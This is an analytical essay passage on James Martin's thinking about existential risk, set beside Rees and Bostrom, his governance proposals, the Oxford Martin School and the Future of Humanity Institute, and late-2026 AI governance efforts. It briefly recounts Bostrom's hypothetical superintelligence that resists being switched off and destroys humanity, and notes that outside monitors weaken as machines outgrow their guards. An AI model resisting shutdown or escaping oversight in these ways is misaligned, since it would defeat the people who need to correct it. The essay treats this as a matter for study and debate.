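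The odds for civilization are also a personal judgement. Tickell doubted them because he had more faith in people's ingenuity and good sense once they recognized a problem. Rees worried that modern societies are brittle. In the Future of Life Institute's interview, he contrasted them with medieval towns, where life went on after the Black Death killed nearly half the inhabitants. He predicted "complete social breakdown" in the United States if a plague affected even 1 per cent of its people, because hospitals could not treat everyone. COVID-19 was much less deadly than the Black Death, but it infected far more than 1 per cent of Americans without causing such a collapse, which suggests that modern societies are tougher than Rees thought.

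### Dangerous experiments and lone actors

Martin took two worries from Rees: that expensive scientific research might become too dangerous, and that a "low-budget maverick" might set off something uncontrollable. Both men feared accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Martin called accidental extinction through science perhaps the worst of the problems he discussed and the least probable, while Rees worried most about how many people would be able to cause a catastrophe.

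By 2018 Rees was thinking mainly of biological threats. He told the Future of Life Institute that governments avoid biological weapons because nobody can predict how they will spread, and that a terrorist group with clear aims would hesitate for the same reason. His "worst nightmare" was someone who believed the planet had too many people and would release a pathogen to reduce the population. He also pointed to experiments in Wisconsin and the Netherlands in 2011 that made influenza viruses more virulent and easier to transmit. He thought rules would not be enough, because enforcing them worldwide would be as hopeless as enforcing the drug laws. This is a serious problem for Martin's view that humanity could make itself safe by adopting the right rules.

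Physics experiments look less threatening. Bostrom considered whether a particle accelerator might create a black hole or destroy the vacuum of space. He noted that cosmic rays collide at much higher energies than accelerators produce, which is good evidence that the experiments are safe. He kept physics disasters on his list mainly because physicists keep discovering phenomena that nobody expected.

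Rees spoke about Martin on 23 November 2015 in the Oxford Martin School's tenth-anniversary lecture, "Will technology's dark side eclipse humanity's bright future?", at Oxford's Sheldonian Theatre (Oxford Martin School, 2015). According to the school's report of the lecture, he called Martin "an evangelist for new technology" who was nevertheless anxious that it was advancing too fast for people to cope. He added that the gulf between the way the world could be and the way it is had distressed Martin. A school announcement presented Rees as sharing Martin's view that the next decades would decide humanity's fate.

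Rees made a similar point in *Ideas into Action*, the School's ten-year report. Earth has existed for 45 million centuries, he wrote, and this is the first in which one species can determine the fate of the biosphere. He asked whether computers might "go rogue", but left the question open. In these tributes he supported Martin's claim that the century is special, but did not add that whoever survives it will be safe. Rees had sat on the School's advisory council since 2005, so he was not a neutral judge of its founder.

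### Bostrom's definition and the place of AI

For Martin, an existential risk is one that could end *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as one that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk is global, affecting all of humanity, and terminal, meaning that humanity dies out or can never recover.

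Bostrom's definition is therefore wider, because it includes disasters that people survive. He divided existential disasters into four kinds:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life goes extinct in a sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity can never develop into something greater.
- **Shrieks:** a posthuman civilization arises, but it achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
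- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilization gradually loses almost everything that people value.

Bostrom would call Martin's new Dark Age endurable, however terrible, if humanity eventually recovered. But if the hatred and violence were "unending", as Martin writes in his list, it would be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition, even though *Homo sapiens* survived.

Bostrom's definition is narrower in one respect, because it does not cover the replacement of humans by successors who flourished. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but intelligent life would keep its potential. In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees (2017) expected something similar. He thought it almost certain that genetically engineered descendants or, more likely, machines would surpass human intelligence within one or a few centuries. Martin's one-line definition does not settle whether he would have counted such a replacement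 as extinction, which matters because he looked forward to transforming human beings.

Bostrom included "badly programmed superintelligence" among the bangs. The makers of a superintelligent machine might mistakenly give it a goal that led it to destroy humanity. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He ranked this danger fourth in a rough order of probability, just above an engineered pathogen, but offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

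Bostrom (2014) later made the argument more general in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, saying that most of the final goals a machine might have would lead to humanity's destruction if the machine were capable enough. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a reason, even without hating people, to stop them from switching it off, and might use the atoms in their bodies as material. Rees, by contrast, said in 2018 that people should worry "far more" about biological threats than about AI.

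Martin listed runaway computer intelligence and threats to human existence as separate problems. In his 2007 article, he illustrated existential risk with the release of a genetically modified pathogen, and described the Singularity as a danger of being overwhelmed by uncontrolled change. He may not have expected machines to cause extinction, but the lists are weak evidence for that because their categories overlap. He also listed disease separately, even though his example of an existential risk was a disease. The "combination of risks" in his earlier list may also include computers. Unlike Bostrom, Martin did not spell out how machines might kill everyone.

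Martin had a chance to discuss this with Bostrom when he interviewed him for the film of *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, probably by June 2007, when the film was due to have its American premiere in Seattle. A brief entry by Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), listed the interview's subjects as transhumanism, human extinction scenarios and future technologies. The entry does not mention artificial intelligence, but it may well have come up, since Bostrom had already published his account of superintelligence as an extinction scenario.

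## How Martin wanted dangerous technology governed

Martin believed that humanity could survive the century only by acting deliberately. He described what it should do in the revised Chapter One of *The Meaning of the 21st Century* and in his 2007 article, usually giving each proposal a sentence or two. He explained what a safe world would need more clearly than who would bring it about.

### A Highway Code for technology

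Martin wanted humanity to establish a "Highway Code", after the British book of road rules, so that people could be "reasonably safe" with the forces of technology and globalism. In his image of the teenager in the Lamborghini, the twenty-first century is the driving test. Chapter One does not give any of the code's rules, and Martin does not name the body that would write it or the penalty for breaking it.

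In Britain, examiners decide who may drive, police stop dangerous drivers and courts take licences away. Nobody holds comparable powers over all the states and companies that develop dangerous technology. Britain's road system also continues despite around 1,600 deaths a year, whereas one breach of a code for dangerous technology could be final if it released an engineered pathogen. Martin's order of events makes this worse, because he has humanity take the test first and establish the code afterwards, while real learners study the code before they drive.

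Martin came closest to naming an authority in 2010, when he told Santamaria that the government of the world would probably have to change. He imagined another layer above national governments that would not interfere with them or their sovereignty. Such a body could publish rules and gather information, but it could not force a country to stop a project.

### Accelerating the best and suppressing the worst

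Martin wrote that as technology grows more powerful, so does the need "to accelerate the best technologies and suppress the worst". He counted clean energy among the best. He counted technologies that help weapons of mass destruction to spread among the worst, and wanted them stopped "if possible". He did not say who would decide which technologies belong in each group.

Martin seems to have wanted scientists to restrain their own research. According to a blog review, *The Meaning of the 21st Century by James Martin* (2008), his answer to engineered viruses and portable nuclear bombs relies on the precautionary principle, under which researchers would stop work that they fear will lead to an immensely dangerous weapon. The reviewer objected that rivals could exploit the pause by continuing in secret, and that the scientists who had stopped would then not know how to counter the result. Martin's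 account of smallpox supports this objection, since the Soviet Union secretly built its virus plant after other countries had helped to eradicate the disease.

Bostrom had made a similar proposal, called "differential technological development", in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He wanted people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. Martin and Bostrom both expected technology to keep advancing and wanted to steer it. Bostrom's version is more precise because it concerns the order in which technologies arrive. He thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence that order. Vaccines and sensors, for example, should arrive before new biological weapons.

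An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose a weapon will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 15, and each year with the weapon but no defence carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk over those five years is about 10 per cent. Delaying the weapon by three years and speeding up the defence by two would close the gap, even though both technologies still arrive. Research that brings both forward by two years would leave the gap and the risk unchanged.

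Much research helps both sides in this way. Discovering what makes a virus spread, for example, helps both vaccine designers and weapon designers. Bostrom considered such developments neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them. Martin's division into best and worst has no category for them, although he himself wrote that almost all technology can be used for good or evil.

Computer intelligence is especially hard to classify. Bostrom thought superintelligence was dangerous but worth promoting, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help them with other risks. Martin expected great benefits from intelligent machines but also listed their runaway growth among the century's problems. In Chapter One and the 2007 article, he does not say whether people should speed up or slow down their development.

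### Technical controls

Martin made only one specific proposal for intelligent machines. In a sentence in the 2007 article, he wrote that people would need technical controls to "ensure that our machines act in our best interests". Engineers would presumably build these controls, but he did not describe any.

The phrase could cover two approaches. Engineers might restrain a machine from outside, with an off switch or a second system that monitors it, or they might design its goals so that it had no reason to harm people. Outside restraints become less reliable as a machine becomes more capable than the people guarding it, as would happen in the singularity. Well-designed goals would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide what "our best interests" are, and people disagree about that.

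By 2010, according to Newman, researchers at FHI were trying to ensure that any superintelligent machine would have a "friendly goal system". She did not attribute the phrase to Martin.

### Wisdom and education

In a 2007 article, Martin partly blamed money for the growing gap between skill and wisdom. He wrote that skills "offer the ways to get wealthy", and that the rush to build more profitable gadgets crowds out deep reflection. If he was right, urging clever people to reflect more will achieve little while the rewards stay the same. He proposed no change to those rewards in the article, but his gift to Oxford partly addressed the problem by paying scholars to study long-term problems.

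He also wanted all young people to learn about the century ahead, including its "possible, probable and preferred futures". He told Santamaria that this required good teachers and that much of the world paid teachers badly. Martin thought politicians and businesspeople needed to understand science too. He thought the public listened more to false science than to real science, and asked how a democracy could work in those conditions.

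Martin is less specific about what the Transition Generation should do with this education. In Chapter One, he expects young people to enter business and challenge its short-term thinking, and he associates protest with the twentieth century. But in The Independent's *The $100 man* (2011), he says he would have joined Britain's student protests if he were 18.

Timing is a larger problem, because someone who was 15 when the book came out won't turn 60, a common age for a head of government, until 2051. By then humanity would be at the narrowest part of the canyon. Until then, the young would have to persuade the older people whom Martin considered short-sighted.

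### Corporate management and its limits

Martin, who had lectured to executives for decades, attributed most of the century's problems to "bad management and absence of foresight". He thought the best corporations were brilliantly managed but applied that skill only where profits were large. He wanted equally good management for problems that no country could solve alone.

Unlike a corporation, humanity has no chief executive who can give orders and no profit figure that shows whether they worked. Martin does not say who would appoint the managers of a global problem, who would pay them or how anyone could dismiss them.

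Most of the obstacles Martin names are matters of incentive, such as election cycles and quarterly profits. Established industries also have a lot to lose. He valued the world's oil reserves at very roughly $60 trillion, and their owners would have to abandon much of that oil if the world moved quickly to other forms of energy. He adds bureaucracy, corruption, harmful subsidies and widespread ignorance. He does not consider what would happen if companies that built intelligent machines came to have a similar financial stake in continuing to build them.

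These obstacles weaken the case for Martin's own remedy, because the executives whose management he admires face the same pressure for quarterly profits. He nevertheless told Santamaria that businesses had more power than politicians to turn things around. According to The Robot Report, he said at the Global Future 2045 congress in 2013 that China and corporations had the discipline for long-term thinking, but the United States and the European Union did not. He added that corporations had a different set of ethics.

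Martin had also told Newman that corporations would become independent of countries and more powerful than them. Such corporations would be among those a Highway Code most needed to restrain. He admired the Chinese government for its ability to act without First World lobbying and delay, but a government with that ability can impose bad policies as quickly as good ones.

### The charge of excessive optimism

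Several reviewers thought Martin too hopeful. Publishers Weekly called the book "just plain crazy in its zeal for emerging technologies" and said Martin expected these technologies to reverse global warming and perhaps let people live to 1,000. Kirkus Reviews found that his outlook "sometimes verges on Pollyanna territory", citing his prediction that by 2050 most people would know the world's diverse cultures so well that people would stop shooting at each other.

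Martin suggested that governments might divide the public into security categories, and he said that the law should help guard privacy. In 2008, a reviewer of the paperback, *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, found this careless because Martin barely discussed the dangers of storing so much data about people. Martin had a reason to consider surveillance, since it is one of the few ways to find a lone maverick before an attack, but his rules would also have to protect people from the governments watching them.

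Martin's text does contain an answer to the general charge. In Chapter One, he distinguishes "the right thing to do" from "the most likely thing to happen", and he was often gloomy about the second. He thought life in the poorest nations would probably get worse because they were not getting the help they needed. In the 2011 profile, he predicted that business as usual would lead to a "giga-famine" by mid-century, killing more than a billion people. His optimism was about what people could achieve if they acted well.

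This answer does not address the objection that the science writer John Gribbin raised in The Independent's *The Meaning of the 21st Century, by James Martin*. Gribbin thought people were unlikely to carry out the political, social and religious reforms that Martin's solutions required. He also recalled reading in the mid-1950s about similar "singularities" that were supposed to bring paradise by 2000. Martin's hopeful forecast depends on these reforms, and apart from his faith in the young he gives little reason to expect them.

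### The gift to Oxford

Martin began funding research at Oxford before the book came out. In March 2004 Times Higher Education reported that he had promised £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation. In 2005 he made the much larger gift that created the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School.

Sources differ on the size of that gift. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) put it at £60 million, or $100 million. Newman (2010) gave the same dollar figure but converted it to £66 million. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) put it at more than £70 million, and Martin's biographer Crofts at "well in excess of £100-million".

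Accounts of Martin's giving differ partly because he made a second pledge. In March 2009 he offered $50 million to match gifts from other donors, and 30 donors took up the whole offer within a year, according to the Oxford Martin School. This brought his total to $150 million, or about £100 million at the exchange rates of the time. The School's figures of $100 million in 2005 and $50 million later are the most reliable. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* reported that the original endowment would provide about £3 million a year for research in perpetuity.

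Martin thought university researchers had become too specialised to solve humanity's biggest problems. He approached Harvard, Yale and Stanford, but feared that an American school would concentrate almost entirely on technology. He said that scientists at Oxford talked to philosophers. By early 2011 the School had 30 institutes, each with about eight academics from various disciplines.

He also wanted the School's conclusions to reach governments and corporations. Its main attempt was the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, chaired by Pascal Lamy, the former head of the World Trade Organization. The commission published its report, *Now for the Long Term*, in October 2013, four months after Martin died. The Oxford Martin School's tribute *Dr James Martin 1933 –2013* (2014) reports that readers accessed it more than a million times in its first months. This suggests interest in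 the report but doesn't show that it changed policy.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when he learned, through the philosopher Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to fund research on the future. By Ough's account, Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the 2005 gift paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The institute described itself as established "initially for a 3-year period", and Ough reports that the seed grant was enough to fund a few people for that time. The Decoder reports that the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics also supported the institute early on.

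According to a more colourful story, Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner. Ough told it as "FHI lore" in Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, with Bostrom seated next to Martin. Ough is more cautious in his 2025 book. Bostrom told him that there was no single turning point, and could no longer remember which dinner happened when. An unnamed early member of the institute said that Martin was "blown away", but Ough acknowledges that the anecdote is second-hand.

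Bostrom hired three researchers, who at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. He and one of them, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, also wrote an influential paper on the technology needed to copy a human brain into a computer. Martin dismissed such uploading as nonsense, so the institute was evidently free to pursue ideas that its benefactor rejected.

In the early 2010s, as machine learning advanced, Bostrom and his colleagues focused more on AI and largely wound down the work on enhancement. The School paid for related research from 2011 to 2015, through the programme described in the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. Bostrom was then writing a book about catastrophic risks in general. Its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller. Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it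 the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI.

Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at FHI, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Martin might have called a technical control. In this method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Ough writes that it underlies every major large language model. The method works less well when people cannot judge whether an answer is good, as Martin expected would happen with alien intelligence.

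The institute's relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, deteriorated. The university imposed a hiring freeze in late 2020. Staff complained of bureaucracy, and one calculated that processing a small grant took 308 emails after the funder and the university had approved it. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that the institute had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who resigned in 2021, thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people.

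FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds". The university said only that it had considered the best structures for its research. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Martin had wanted to overcome this kind of division between disciplines, but his School did not protect the institute from it.

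Martin's money made FHI possible, but there is little evidence that he intended it to specialise in AI. In 2005 The Independent listed climate change, ageing, inequality and epidemics among the School's subjects, without mentioning AI. The institute turned towards AI after its three-year seed grant ended, and *Superintelligence* came out the year after Martin died.

In 2025 the School's work on AI included its AI Governance Initiative, led by the political scientist Robert Trager. The initiative's report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) examined how countries could check whether others were keeping to an agreement on AI. Any Highway Code between rival countries would need such checks, because each would fear that the others were cheating.

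### Rules of the road in late 2026

By late 2026 the United States had a rough but voluntary equivalent of Martin's Highway Code for AI, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a speed limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. This requires a reliable measure of AI ability, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the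 frontier* (December 2026) that companies could easily game the suggested one, which is how well a model predicts text. Both schemes depend on companies that face the commercial pressures Martin named as obstacles to cooperate. Anthropic slowed down on its own. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
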